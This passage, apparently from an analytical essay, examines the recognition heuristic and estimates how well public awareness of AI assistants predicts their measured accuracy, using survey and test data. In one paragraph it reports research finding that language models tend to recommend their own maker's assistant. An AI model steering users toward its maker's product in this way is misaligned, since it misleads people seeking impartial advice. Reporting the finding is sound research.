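| Recognition alone | 40 of 40 | 10 of 10 |
| Other knowledge | 28 of 40 | 3 of 10 |
| All pairs | 68 of 80 (85%) | 13 of 20 (65%) |

The person picks the known assistant in 81 of 100 pairs, an accordance rate of 81%, but uses the heuristic in only 50 of them.

A researcher sees only the bottom row, but can estimate b from the pairs in which the person knows both names. A person who never relied on recognition alone would pick the known assistant 70% of the time when it was better and 30% of the time when it was worse, while one who always did would pick it every time. The observed 85% and 65% are each halfway between these extremes, so r is 0.5. In symbols, the two shares are r + (1 − r)b and r + (1 − r)(1 − b).

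People who use recognition alone can't tell when it is about to mislead them, so they should choose a familiar option as often when it is wrong as when it is right. In an experiment by Hilbig and Pohl that Goldstein cites, participants chose the familiar city 82% of the time when it was the right answer and 76% when it was the wrong one. The difference is small, but it is a sign that they were using something besides recognition.

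According to Goldstein, Hilbig and colleagues applied the r-model to several data sets and estimated that people decided by recognition alone between 62% and 76% of the time. That is well below the 90% of choices that usually match the recognition heuristic, but still a majority.

The estimates depend on the model's assumptions. The basic model assumes that further knowledge is equally accurate whether a person knows one object or both, which is questionable because a person who knows only one has nothing to compare it with. Filevich, Horn and Kühn (2017), in *Within-person adaptivity in frugal judgments from memory*, note that r could measure how heavily people weigh recognition against other information, rather than how often they use recognition alone.

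### Whether another model does better

Defenders of the heuristic also reply that its critics have no better theory. A person who chooses an unrecognized option over a recognized one may be weighing recognition against other facts, but may also be guessing or relying on a single other fact. Goldstein complains that researchers who claimed that people weigh the evidence rarely specified a model of how people do this and tested it against the heuristic.

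Marewski and colleagues did run such a test, using people's forecasts of elections. They built five models that combined recognition with other facts about the recognized candidate or party. Each model had adjustable weights, so it could make the same predictions as the recognition heuristic or the opposite ones, whereas the heuristic had nothing to adjust. A model with adjustable weights can easily fit the judgments used to set them, so they compared how well the models and the heuristic predicted new judgments. None of the five models predicted better than the heuristic.

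Pachur concludes that more evidence that people sometimes depart from the rule is not very useful, because precise enough measurements would refute almost any model in psychology. This argument defends the heuristic well as an approximation, but gives weaker support to the claim that people ignore everything except recognition, because a simple rule can predict choices well even if people also consider other information. The test also covered only five models.

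The recognition heuristic gives a good first prediction of a typical choice between a known and an unknown name. It is less reliable when people have learned something bad about the known option, because many will take that into account.

### Judging whether recognition is informative

Researchers agree that people don't choose the familiar name for every question. Goldstein describes two steps. First, people notice that they recognize one object and not the other. Then, in a step Goldstein calls *evaluation*, they judge whether recognition is a sensible guide to the question, and if they decide it isn't, they don't use the heuristic.

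In Pohl's experiment with Swiss cities, when participants judged which of two cities had more inhabitants, they chose the one they recognized 89% of the time. When they judged the cities' distance from Interlaken, near the centre of Switzerland, they chose the recognized city 54% of the time. They were right to treat the questions differently, because recognition is a good guide only to population. Filevich and colleagues estimated the participants' reliance on recognition at 0.66 for population and 0.08 for distance.

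But participants varied widely around the average of 54%. Pohl found that some almost always chose the recognized city in the distance task, while others almost always chose the unrecognized one. Neither group did better than chance. Pohl suggests that they may have relied on recognition because they had no other basis for choosing.

Goldstein compares 11 studies and finds that people followed recognition more often where it was a better guide, with a correlation of 0.64. The correlation was 0.57 in a broader collection of 43 experimental conditions, which includes tests outside the heuristic's intended range. But these studies had different participants and materials, so they can't show that any one person adjusts how much they rely on recognition.

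Filevich and colleagues therefore gave both kinds of question to the same people. Ninety-nine Americans compared cities in 70 pairs, once by population and once by which city was closer to Dubai. Recognition predicted population fairly well (α = 0.77) but was slightly worse than chance for distance (α = 0.45). Using a version of the r-model, the researchers estimated that participants relied on recognition with a probability of 0.79 for population and 0.22 for distance. Eighty-seven of the 99 relied on it more for population than for distance. The participants worked online, and about half left the browser tab at least once, perhaps to look something up. The main results were the same among the 50 who never left it.

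The distance task also shows how misleading accordance can be. Participants chose the recognized city 64% of the time, but the model estimates that they relied on recognition in only about a fifth of such choices.

People are much worse at judging how useful their *own* recognition is. Filevich and colleagues found no reliable relationship between a participant's α and how much that person relied on recognition. In an earlier study of British cities that Goldstein describes, participants estimated how often recognition would lead them to the right answer. Their average estimate matched the true average of 0.71, but the people who gave high estimates were no more likely to have a high α. People seem to have a fair idea of how useful recognition is in general, without knowing how useful it is for the particular names they have heard.

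Knowledge about a particular object can also stop people from relying on recognition. Pachur and Hertwig asked which of two infectious diseases was more common. Most participants had heard of leprosy and knew it had nearly disappeared, and they chose an unfamiliar disease over it 85% of the time. Judging whether recognition is a good guide seems to take effort. Goldstein reports that when recognition was a poor guide, quick answers followed it more often than slow answers did, and that older adults were less able than younger ones to tell when it was useful.

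Evaluation explains many of the results that didn't fit the original theory, but Pohl thinks it makes the theory much less simple. In the original shortcut, a person who recognizes only one name chooses it without searching their memory further. If they must first check whether they know any reason not to rely on recognition, they have to do much of the search that the shortcut was supposed to avoid. Pohl argues that the revised theory comes close to the claim that people use recognition when they have nothing better, which few critics would deny. Goldstein acknowledges that psychologists don't yet have a good understanding of how evaluation works.

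### When both names are familiar or one is uncertain

Schooler and Hertwig proposed the *fluency heuristic* for pairs in which a person knows both names. The person infers that the object they recognize faster has the higher criterion value. In Goldstein's example, a person has heard of the tennis players Andy Roddick and Tommy Robredo but remembers nothing else about them. If they recognize Roddick's name sooner, they bet on Roddick. The reasoning is similar to that of the recognition heuristic, because people usually recognize a name faster if they have come across it often.

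The evidence that people use the fluency heuristic is poor, although it would be an obvious explanation for a preference between two well-known AI assistants. Pohl reports that he and two colleagues estimated how often people choose by speed of recognition alone and found that it was very rare. People who know both names usually have other information and seem to use it.

Recognition can also be a matter of degree. A person may be sure that they have heard of ChatGPT, sure that they have never heard of a second assistant, and unsure whether they have seen a third in an advertisement. The *memory-state heuristic*, proposed by Erdfelder and colleagues, treats these as three different memory states. It assumes that people who are uncertain guess when asked whether they recognize a name. When two names are in different states, people tend to choose the one they are more certain they know, and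 the tendency is strongest when they are certain that they know one and certain that they don't know the other.

Castela and colleagues tested this idea with 16 sets of data in which people had compared the sizes of cities. The participants had said not only which cities they recognized but also whether they knew anything more about them. The theories make different predictions about how this further knowledge affects the use of recognition:

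- If people decide by recognition alone, it should make no difference whether they know more about the familiar city.
- If people weigh up whatever they know, they should rely on recognition *less* when they know more, because they have other information to use.
- If the memory-state heuristic is right, they should rely on recognition *more* when they know more, because they are more likely to be certain that they have heard of the city.

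The results favoured the memory-state heuristic. On average, people relied on recognition with a probability of 0.77 when they knew more about the familiar city and 0.57 when they knew only its name. The best-fitting model included a difference in this direction in 15 of the 16 data sets. In the other, where participants had to answer quickly, it included no difference.

This is a problem both for the strict rule, which treats all recognized names alike, and for critics who think that further knowledge replaces recognition. The memory-state heuristic can also explain some of the response times that critics had used against the recognition heuristic. People answer faster when they know more about the familiar city. Pachur explains that they may be recognizing the name faster rather than using the extra knowledge, because people tend to know more about the names they recognize quickly.

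### What the strict rule predicts about products

Nearly all of these experiments were about cities, and none was about AI assistants. But the strict rule is precise enough to make predictions about any product that people choose from memory:

- It applies only if the person has never heard of one of the products. If someone knows both ChatGPT and Gemini and trusts ChatGPT more, the recognition heuristic can't be the reason. With a longer list, Pohl and colleagues explain, the rule puts every known product above every unknown one, but it doesn't rank the known ones.
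- Learning the other product's name should remove the familiar one's advantage.
- Hearing a name more often shouldn't matter once the person recognizes it. As Goldstein notes, 10 encounters count the same as 60.
- People should rely on recognition less for qualities that they think have little to do with fame. They might use it to judge which assistant has more users, but not which one has the shorter name.
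- Further facts about the known product shouldn't change the choice. A person who learns that a familiar assistant has an old-fashioned design and few features should still expect it to be more accurate than an unknown one. The exception is a fact that settles the question directly, such as a test in which the familiar assistant was the least accurate of all those on the market.

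## Which AI assistants people know and which they trust

Surveys show how often people know one AI assistant but not another, which is when the recognition heuristic applies. They also show how many people trust each assistant, but those figures favour famous products because people can't say they trust something they have never heard of. If twice as many people know one assistant as another, twice as many will tend to trust it, even if nobody treats its fame as a clue to its quality.

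### Awareness and trust in 2025

The most detailed figures come from the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and News Report 2025*. The Institute, a journalism research centre at the University of Oxford, surveyed about 2,000 people in each of six countries (Argentina, Denmark, France, Japan, the UK and the US) in June and July 2025. Respondents saw a list of 13 AI tools and said which they had heard of and how much they trusted or distrusted each. The table gives six-country averages for eight of the tools. The last two columns are an extra calculation that divides the trust and distrust shares by awareness.

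| Tool | Heard of it | Trust | Distrust | Net trust | Trust among those who know it | Distrust among those who know it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 73% | 29% | 17% | +12 | 40% | 23% |
| Gemini | 50% | 18% | 11% | +7 | 36% | 22% |
| Meta AI | 46% | 12% | 15% | −4 | 26% | 33% |
| Copilot | 32% | 12% | 7% | +5 | 38% | 22% |
| DeepSeek | 20% | 4% | 8% | −4 | 20% | 40% |
| Grok | 15% | 4% | 6% | −2 | 27% | 40% |
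| Claude | 7% | 3% | 1% | +2 | 43% | 14% |
| Perplexity | 6% | 2% | 1% | +1 | 33% | 17% |

Net trust is trust minus distrust. It doesn't always equal the difference between the rounded figures beside it. The Institute considers scores as small as those of the last three tools too close to zero to mean much.

ChatGPT was the best-known tool in every country, with awareness ranging from 68% in Argentina to 79% in Denmark. Awareness of its competitors varied much more between countries. Gemini ranged from 36% in Denmark to 59% in the US, Copilot from 21% in Argentina to 45% in the UK, and DeepSeek from 11% in Argentina to 27% in the US. Awareness was at most 13% for Claude and 9% for Perplexity.

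### How much of ChatGPT's lead remains

If we count everyone, ChatGPT is 11 points ahead of Gemini on trust and 17 points ahead of Copilot. Among people who have heard of each product, its lead is only about 4 points over Gemini and 2 over Copilot. Most of ChatGPT's lead over these two came from people who hadn't heard of them and so couldn't trust them. Its lead over Meta AI hardly changes, falling from 17 points to 14, so name recognition explains little of that gap.

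The polling company YouGov asked a question closer to the criterion of accuracy. For its *U.S. AI brand rankings 2026* (2026), people who used generative AI said which tools they thought gave accurate or inaccurate information. *UK AI brand rankings 2026* (2026) used the same question. The net score is the share who said "accurate" minus the share who said "inaccurate".

| Country and tool | Heard of it | Net accuracy score, all AI users | Net accuracy score, those who know the tool |
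|---|---|---|---|
| US, ChatGPT | 94.3% | 30.3 | 32.1 |
| US, Claude | 59.3% | 14.4 | 24.3 |
| UK, ChatGPT | 92.7% | 7.3 | 7.9 |
| UK, Claude | 36.6% | 1.9 | 5.2 |

YouGov published the adjusted scores for Claude, and dividing ChatGPT's scores by its awareness gives the equivalent figures. The adjustment roughly halves ChatGPT's lead in both countries, from 15.9 points to 7.8 in the US and from 5.4 to 2.7 in the UK.

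Dividing the share of people who trust an assistant by the share who know it gives only a rough estimate of trust among those who know it, and the estimate is least precise for the least-known products. In the Reuters Institute survey, Claude's figures were 3% for trust and 7% for awareness. Before rounding, these could have been anywhere from 2.5% to 3.5% and from 6.5% to 7.5%, so trust among people who knew Claude could have been anywhere from 33% to 54%. The table is too imprecise to show whether they trusted Claude more than people who knew ChatGPT trusted ChatGPT.

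The calculation also compares different groups of people. Nearly three quarters of the public had heard of ChatGPT, but only a small minority had heard of Claude, and that minority was probably more educated than the public as a whole. In *What Do Americans Know About Big Tech and AI Companies?*, Alvarez, Clark and Halsey (2026) found that awareness of Anthropic, which makes Claude, was 26 points higher among American voters with a postgraduate degree than among those who had not gone beyond high school. Graduates also tend to trust AI companies more. *The AI Trust Report* (Laughlin, 2026), which uses survey data from the polling company Morning Consult, gives an average net trust in ten AI brands of 17.9 among American college graduates and 8.3 among other adults. Claude may therefore do well among those who know it partly because they are more educated, and its average trust might fall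 if more people heard of it.

### What changed in 2026

In February 2026, 87% of American adults had heard of AI chatbots, up from 72% in 2024, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026). Individual assistants have also become better known. Only 13% of Americans knew Claude in the 2025 survey, but 59% of American AI users knew it in YouGov's data from February to July 2026. YouGov's figure should be higher because its sample excludes people who don't use AI, but that can't explain the whole increase. At least 36% of Americans used AI weekly in 2025, so even if everyone who knew Claude was a weekly user, at most about 36% of weekly users (13 out of 36) knew it.

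Alvarez and colleagues asked 2,187 registered voters in March 2026 which technology companies they had heard of. OpenAI was known to 74%, Anthropic to 47%, DeepSeek to 42% and xAI, which makes Grok, to 15%. At least 92% had heard of each of the five large older companies, including Google, Microsoft and Meta. Only 1.8% said they had heard of Moros, a company the researchers had invented, but such mistakes may largely account for the figures of 2% or 3% for the most obscure tools in the 2025 survey.

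Trust did not rise with awareness. In Laughlin's data, the share of Americans who don't trust AI at all rose from 27% in August 2025 to 36% in May 2026. Seven of the ten leading AI brands lost net trust in the year to April 2026. Gemini was the clear exception, gaining 6 points. Anthropic gained 1.4, while OpenAI lost 2.2, Meta AI 5 and xAI 5.5.

Gemini's lead on trust is now also larger than its fame would suggest. Among Americans who expressed an opinion about each brand, 72% trusted Gemini, 70% Copilot, 65% Anthropic, 58% OpenAI and 56% Meta AI. Meta AI is last, although more people have an opinion about it than about any of the others (68% of adults, against 26% for Anthropic). These figures are not directly comparable with the 2025 ones. Morning Consult asks whether people trust a brand "to do the right thing", which covers much more than accuracy, and those without an opinion include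 both people who don't know the name and people who know it but are undecided.

Trust scores can also differ depending on whether respondents rate a product or the company that makes it. In the US in April 2026, ChatGPT had a net trust of +18, while OpenAI had about +9.

### Comparing the surveys with the strict rule

The awareness figures for the 13 tools in the 2025 survey add up to 282%, so the average respondent had heard of 2.8 of them. Someone who knows 3 of the 13 recognizes exactly one name in 3 × 10 = 30 of the 78 possible pairs (38%), both names in 3, and neither in 45. The recognition heuristic requires recognizing exactly one name, so this person can't use it in most pairs.

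But hardly anyone has to choose between Manus AI and You.com, the two least-known names on the list. If someone considers only the four best-known tools and has heard of three, the heuristic applies to 3 of the 6 pairs. Once they hear of the fourth, it applies to none. Awareness of the biggest names is rising, so the heuristic is gradually applying to fewer of the choices people make most often. It still applies to many people choosing between ChatGPT and Claude. YouGov's figures imply that at least 35% of American AI users know ChatGPT but not Claude, and in the UK the share is at least 56%.

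Recognition alone does not seem to be enough to make people trust an AI assistant. In the 2025 survey, far more people had heard of Meta AI than of Copilot, but the same share trusted each, and about twice as many distrusted Meta AI as distrusted Copilot. Among people who had heard of DeepSeek, twice as many distrusted it as trusted it.

These results don't contradict the heuristic, which only ranks a known product above unknown ones. A person may distrust DeepSeek and still expect it to be more accurate than an assistant they have never heard of. They may also distrust it for reasons unrelated to accuracy, such as how it handles their data. Testing the heuristic would require asking people who distrust DeepSeek whether they expect better answers from it or from an assistant they don't recognize, which none of these surveys did.

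Differences in trust between countries are harder to explain by recognition. In both the UK and the US, 73% of people had heard of ChatGPT, but 20% trusted it in the UK and 27% in the US. Of the six countries, Argentina had the lowest awareness of ChatGPT and the highest trust in it, at 37%. Among people who had heard of ChatGPT, about 27% trusted it in the UK and 54% in Argentina. The heuristic treats recognition as all or nothing, so it can't explain why Argentines who recognize ChatGPT are twice as likely to trust it as British people who do. In most of the countries, more people distrusted DeepSeek than trusted it, but its net trust score was positive (+3) in Argentina, where only 11% had heard of it.

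Laughlin found even larger differences across 28 countries in 2026. ChatGPT's net trust was +80 in Nigeria, +73 in India, +21 in Japan and +3 in Canada. Recognition may influence which assistants people consider, but these differences must have other causes.

### How the names became known

AI assistants have become famous through several mediators, and few of them required the assistant to be more accurate than its competitors.

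ChatGPT had the advantage of being early. In the Reuters Institute's first survey, in spring 2024, 54% of people had heard of ChatGPT and no more than 17% had heard of any other tool on the list. The Harris Poll, a US market research company, found that awareness of ChatGPT among Gen Z and Millennial Americans rose from 46% in April 2023 to 93%, before OpenAI had run a major advertising campaign. Harris credits the product's usefulness and word of mouth as well as its early start. The awareness figures don't show how much each contributed, and they probably reinforced one another, since people had few other assistants to recommend in 2023.

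The Reuters Institute suggests that DeepSeek reached 20% awareness because of heavy news coverage of its R1 model, released in January 2025, which many saw as a threat to American dominance in AI. The usage figures fit this explanation. Only 2% of people used DeepSeek weekly, or about one in ten of those who had heard of it, compared with about three in ten for ChatGPT. Most people who knew the name must have learned it some way other than through regular use.

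Scandal can also make an assistant better known. Awareness of Grok rose from 3% to 15% between the 2024 and 2025 surveys, and the Institute notes that Grok often made headlines, including for praising Adolf Hitler. That episode happened in July 2025, after the US and UK interviews had ended, so it can't explain why awareness of Grok was highest in those two countries (26% and 21%). Earlier controversies and Grok's place inside the social network X may have contributed.

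Anthropic's dispute with the US Defense Department drew a great deal of news coverage in early 2026. Soon afterwards, Alvarez and colleagues found that awareness of the company was 20 points higher among Democrats than among Republicans, a much larger gap than for any other AI company in their survey. Exposure to political news may explain the gap, but the researchers didn't ask where people had heard of Anthropic. Pew Research Center's *ChatGPT tops the list of chatbots Americans use, across age groups* (2026) reports that only 6% of American adults had ever used Claude as of February 2026, so first-hand use can't account for most of the company's fame.

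Large technology companies can also make an assistant known by putting it inside a product that people already use. Between the 2024 and 2025 surveys, awareness rose from 17% to 50% for Gemini, from 14% to 46% for Meta AI and from 15% to 32% for Copilot. Awareness of Claude, which was not built into such a product, rose from 3% to 7%. Meta AI appears inside WhatsApp, and it was best known in Argentina (63%), where three quarters of people use WhatsApp. Weekly use of Meta AI and Copilot barely differed by age, whereas 47% of people aged 18 to 24 used ChatGPT weekly, compared with 9% of those aged 55 and over. The Reuters Institute thinks age matters less for Meta AI and Copilot because they come with software that all age groups use.

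People come across such assistants without looking for them. In the Reuters Institute's nine-country survey in 2026, 57% of respondents had seen AI-generated answers in a search engine during the previous week (Simon (2026), *AI is becoming an information gateway*). Laughlin found that Meta AI was the only AI brand that most Americans who don't use AI had an opinion about, probably because they know Meta and Facebook. An assistant can also inherit a good reputation from a related brand. Google Search is the most trusted brand of any kind in Japan, and Laughlin thinks this has helped Gemini there.

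In February 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta all paid to advertise during the Super Bowl, the most-watched broadcast in American television. Anthropic used its advertisements to mock OpenAI's decision to put advertising in ChatGPT, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called them "clearly dishonest" (Fortune, 2026). According to eMarketer, visits to Claude's site rose by 6.5% after the game, while daily users rose by 2.7% for ChatGPT and 1.4% for Gemini.

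Those figures measure use, though, and the evidence that advertising made the names better known is indirect. eMarketer's *Claude's paid subscriber surge reveals competitive shift in consumer AI* (2026) reports that Claude's paid subscriptions more than doubled in early 2026 in card data from about 28 million American consumers. The steepest rise was from late January through February, which included both the Super Bowl and news of the Defense Department dispute, so it is hard to say how much either contributed. In the UK, the share of AI users who liked Gemini best rose from 7.0% in March 2026 to 11.4% in July, while Google was running an eight-week marketing campaign. YouGov notes the overlap but doesn't attribute the rise to the campaign.

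People can also hear about an assistant from another assistant, or from the one they already use. Parikh (2026), in *How Language Models Learn Taste*, put short questions about 42 kinds of product to 102 AI models. When Parikh asked them to name an AI assistant, the most common answer was Siri. When he asked them to recommend one, it was ChatGPT, and when he then asked which one they would pick, it was Claude. But models tend to favour their own maker's assistant. Anthropic's models recommended Claude in 92% of their answers, compared with 15% for other companies' models.

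Parikh studied what models answer but didn't measure what people learn from those answers, so nobody yet knows how much fame spreads this way. The effect could become large, because 20% of people in Simon's data had asked an AI for advice in the previous week. An assistant with many users would then have an advantage that doesn't depend on its accuracy, since more people would ask it which assistant to use.

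## How well an assistant's fame predicts its accuracy

To estimate α for AI assistants, we need to know how accurate each assistant is and how many people have heard of it. Journalists and consumer groups have tested accuracy by putting the same questions to several assistants, and surveys have measured awareness. In the 2025 data, α is below 0.5 on every measure that follows, so people who knew only one of two assistants would usually have done better to pick the other. But this result depends heavily on which assistants are compared and what counts as accurate.

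### Estimating α for a whole population

Calculating one person's α requires a list of the names that person recognizes. Surveys usually publish only the share of people who have heard of each product. If a is an assistant's awareness, and if knowing one assistant has nothing to do with knowing another, then the share of people who know assistant i but not assistant j is aᵢ(1 − aⱼ). This gives a formula for the group:

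α = Σ a_better(1 − a_worse) / Σ [aᵢ(1 − aⱼ) + aⱼ(1 − aᵢ)]

Both sums run over every pair of assistants in the reference class. The denominator counts the cases in which someone recognizes exactly one of the two, and the numerator counts those in which the recognized assistant is the more accurate one.

Suppose 15% of people know the better assistant and 75% know the worse one. Then 0.15 × 0.25 = 3.75% of people know only the better one, and 0.75 × 0.85 = 63.75% know only the worse one. So α is 3.75 / 67.5, or about 0.06. Of the people who could use the recognition heuristic, 94% would choose the worse assistant.

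The formula pools everyone's pairs, so people who know exactly one of the two names in many pairs count for more than they would in an average of individual values, such as Goldstein and Gigerenzer's average for their Berlin participants.

People who have heard of one assistant are more likely to have heard of others, so recognition of different assistants is not independent. Someone who has heard of Claude, for example, has almost certainly heard of ChatGPT. In the Reuters Institute survey, 10% of people had heard of none of the 13 tools. If recognition were independent, the survey's awareness figures would imply only about 2%.

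This error probably makes the formula's estimate of α too close to 0.5, whether the estimate is above or below 0.5. If more people know both assistants than the formula assumes, the number who know only the better one and the number who know only the worse one fall by the same amount, which moves α further from 0.5. In the invented example, if everyone who knew the better assistant also knew the worse one, α would be 0 instead of 0.06.

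### Tests of named assistants

The largest test is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), which the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) ran with the BBC. In May and June 2025, 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 questions about the news to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The researchers took the questions from real searches and did not choose them to trip up the assistants. Journalists rated 2,709 answers without knowing which assistant had written them.

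| Assistant | Significant factual problems | Completely accurate | Significant sourcing problems | Any significant problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 19.9% | 46.6% | 24% | 36% |
| Copilot | 18.4% | 53.3% | 15% | 37% |
| Gemini | 13.9% | 47.7% | 72% | 76% |
| Perplexity | 16.3% | 53.7% | 15% | 30% |

The first two columns come from the EBU's raw counts and leave out errors in direct quotations. When those errors are included, all four assistants had significant accuracy problems in 18–22% of answers. Gemini had the fewest significant factual problems but by far the most problems with sources, such as claims that the cited page didn't support.

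The British consumer organisation Which? asked six tools 40 questions about money, law, health, consumer rights and travel. Its experts rated each answer for accuracy, relevance, clarity, usefulness and ethical responsibility, and combined the ratings into a score out of 100. Perplexity scored 71, Google's AI Overviews 70, Gemini 69, Copilot 68, ChatGPT 64 and Meta AI 55, according to TechRound. ChatGPT, which came fifth, was the most used tool in a survey Which? ran alongside the test. The Star's *'Glaring errors': You still can't trust any AI answer, research shows* (2026) describes the scores as shares of correct answers and gives slightly different numbers, but the order is the same.

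NewsGuard (2025), a company that rates the reliability of news sources, tests how often chatbots repeat false claims circulating in the news. Its researchers ask about each claim in three ways: neutrally, in a way that assumes the claim is true, and in a way designed to get around the chatbot's safeguards (Axios, *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation*, 2025). In August 2025, Claude repeated false claims in 10% of its answers and Gemini in 17%. The rate was 37% for Copilot and Mistral's Le Chat, 40% for ChatGPT and Meta AI, 47% for Perplexity and 57% for Inflection's Pi (The Decoder lists them all). These rates are consistent with about 30 answers per chatbot, so a single answer could change a score by more than three percentage points.

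CJR's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* describes a narrower test, which the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University ran on eight AI search tools in February 2025. The center gave each tool excerpts from 200 news articles and asked for the headline, publisher, date and web address. Perplexity was wrong 37% of the time, ChatGPT 67% and Grok 3 94%. Copilot declined more questions than it answered. The paid versions of Perplexity and Grok gave more right answers than the free ones, but also more wrong answers, because they declined less often. How the tools rank therefore depends on whether a user cares more about getting right answers or avoiding wrong ones.

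### The value of α in 2025

The Reuters Institute's awareness figures are from almost the same weeks as the EBU's answers. Average awareness across six countries was 73% for ChatGPT, 50% for Gemini, 32% for Copilot and 6% for Perplexity. Gemini did better than ChatGPT on significant factual problems, but only 0.50 × 0.27 = 13.5% of people knew Gemini and not ChatGPT, while 0.73 × 0.50 = 36.5% knew ChatGPT and not Gemini. Across all six pairs of assistants, the shares who knew only the better one add up to 1.09, and the shares who knew exactly one add up to 3.13, which gives an α of 1.09 / 3.13 = 0.35.

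The table gives α for five measures. It uses the six-country awareness figures except in the row for Which?, where British figures fit better.

| Measure | Order, most accurate first | α |
|---|---|---|
| EBU, significant factual problems | Gemini, Perplexity, Copilot, ChatGPT | 0.35 |
| EBU, completely accurate answers | Perplexity, Copilot, Gemini, ChatGPT | 0.15 |
| EBU, any significant problem | Perplexity, ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini | 0.35 |
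| Which?, overall score | Perplexity, Gemini, Copilot, ChatGPT, Meta AI | 0.27 |
| NewsGuard, false claims repeated | Claude, Gemini, Copilot and Mistral (tied), ChatGPT and Meta AI (tied), Perplexity | 0.43 |

The calculation skips tied pairs. It also leaves out Grok, You.com, and two products the awareness survey didn't cover, Google's AI Overviews and Pi. NewsGuard's average of 35% for all ten chatbots implies that Grok and You.com repeated false claims about a third of the time on average. If each did so exactly a third of the time, including them would lower α from 0.43 to 0.40. For the Tow Center's test, the figures for Perplexity, ChatGPT and Grok 3 give an α of 0.44, but three products are too few to rely on.

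The lowest value, 0.15, is the minimum possible α for those four assistants and awareness figures, because their order of accuracy is exactly the reverse of their order of fame. The minimum is above zero because a few people have heard only of the less famous assistant in a pair. For the same reason, α could not exceed 0.85 even if the more famous assistant were always more accurate.

These values are too uncertain to justify two decimal places. Each EBU row contains only six pairs of assistants, and α counts a narrow win the same as a wide one. On the measure that counts any significant problem, ChatGPT beat Copilot by one percentage point (36% against 37%). If Copilot had been narrowly ahead, α would have been 0.22 rather than 0.35, although users would have received answers of almost the same quality. The awareness figures also match the EBU data imperfectly, since only three of the six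 countries surveyed for awareness took part in the EBU study.

The result also depends heavily on where Perplexity ranks for accuracy. Only 6% of people had heard of it, so many people knew one of the other three assistants but not Perplexity, and such pairs make up half of all the cases in the EBU calculation. Nearly all of them count against recognition if Perplexity ranks first, and in favour of recognition if it ranks last. NewsGuard's results put Perplexity last among the same four assistants and give an α of 0.65.

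The two kinds of test probably give different results for Perplexity because their questions differ. Two of every three NewsGuard prompts contain a false premise or are designed to get around a safeguard, so the score largely measures how well a chatbot resists being misled. The EBU and Which? questions are closer to what people normally ask, so the lower values of α are probably more relevant to an ordinary user.

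The results agree more when Perplexity is excluded. Gemini did better than Copilot, and Copilot better than ChatGPT, in Which?'s scores, NewsGuard's test and the EBU's count of factual problems. ChatGPT, the most famous assistant, was therefore the least accurate of the three on every measure, though sometimes by very little. For these three assistants, α is about 0.35.

### Changing the reference class

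These tests leave out most of the assistants in an app store, and the recognition heuristic could still help people avoid bad ones there.

NewsGuard's results are the most useful for exploring how well fame predicts accuracy, because they include several little-known chatbots. The table keeps the accuracy scores the same and changes only which products are in the class. The last two rows use invented awareness figures.

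| Reference class | α |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot | 0.35 |
| The seven chatbots in the previous table | 0.43 |
| The seven without Perplexity | 0.27 |
| The seven without Claude | 0.54 |
| The seven and Pi, if 2% of people know Pi | 0.54 |
| The seven and ten obscure apps, if 2% of people know each app and all ten are less accurate than the seven | 0.79 |

Removing one obscure chatbot that did well, or adding one that did badly, raises α from below 0.5 to above it. With ten bad obscure apps in the class, recognition looks like a very good guide, although it is no better than before at choosing among the original seven. Almost all the improvement comes from pairs like ChatGPT and an app that hardly anyone has heard of.

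The last row assumes that obscure assistants are less accurate, but we want to find out whether they are. None of these tests includes amateur apps, abandoned products or assistants that run on small models, so we have no measured α for the whole market. The little-known chatbots that NewsGuard tested had mixed results. Pi, which did not appear on the Reuters Institute's list, was the worst. Mistral, which 4% of people had heard of, tied with Copilot, and Claude, which 7% had heard of, was the best. An unknown app may also run on a famous company's model, and could then be about as accurate as the famous product.

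The choice of assistants also limits what these tests show. NewsGuard set out to test leading chatbots, and the EBU chose assistants that were among the most used and could search the web. Like a product a colleague recommends, a little-known product in such a test was probably included partly because it is good. An α of 0.35 in these tests therefore applies to a person who knows ChatGPT and is offered another product that experts take seriously, and it doesn't justify downloading an unknown app at random.

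Differences in accuracy among the leading products can be too small for their order to be of much practical use. NewsGuard also tested voice assistants with 60 questions each. ChatGPT's voice mode repeated 13 false claims and Gemini's repeated 14, while Amazon's Alexa+ declined to answer any of them. If ChatGPT counts as more accurate than Gemini, α for that pair is about 0.65, using American awareness figures from 2025. Two more mistakes by ChatGPT would have made Gemini the more accurate and lowered α to about 0.35.

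### What the 2026 figures can tell us

In spring 2026, about 85% of American respondents had heard of ChatGPT, 75% of Gemini, 39% of Claude and 38% of Grok, according to Pink's Morning Consult memo *How the Consumer AI Landscape Is Shifting*. The respondents seem to have been AI users rather than all adults, since Pink describes them that way in *ChatGPT Leads the Consumer AI Category on Every Core Mental Availability Metric*.

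Researchers have also kept testing the assistants, but the overall results don't rank them:

- NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) reports that 11 leading chatbots repeated false claims more than 28% of the time in January 2026. That is lower than the 35% of August 2025, though DeepSeek had joined the list in the meantime.
- The company Forum AI asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 questions about the news. Nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained a factual error, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026).
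- In August 2026, NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) described a test with 30 questions about false narratives from China, Iran and Russia. The chatbots did better than NPR expected, while some of the AI summaries in search engines called for more caution.

We have no scores for each assistant in 2026 to match with the awareness figures, so we can only work out the limits of α. For the four assistants in Forum AI's study, the awareness figures allow any α from 0.21, if the less famous assistant is always better, to 0.79, if the more famous one always is. That range is too wide to tell whether recognition helps.

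We can, however, keep the same ranking and change only the awareness figures. In August 2025, NewsGuard ranked Claude above Gemini and Gemini above ChatGPT. For these three, α is 0.15 with American awareness figures from 2025 and 0.18 with those from 2026. Claude became far better known, but ChatGPT was still much more famous, so recognition would have remained a bad guide if the ranking had stayed the same. Disagreements between pollsters make little difference here. YouGov found awareness of Claude about 20 points higher than Pink did, but if Claude is more accurate than ChatGPT, α for the pair is 0.08 with YouGov's figures and 0.10 with Pink's.

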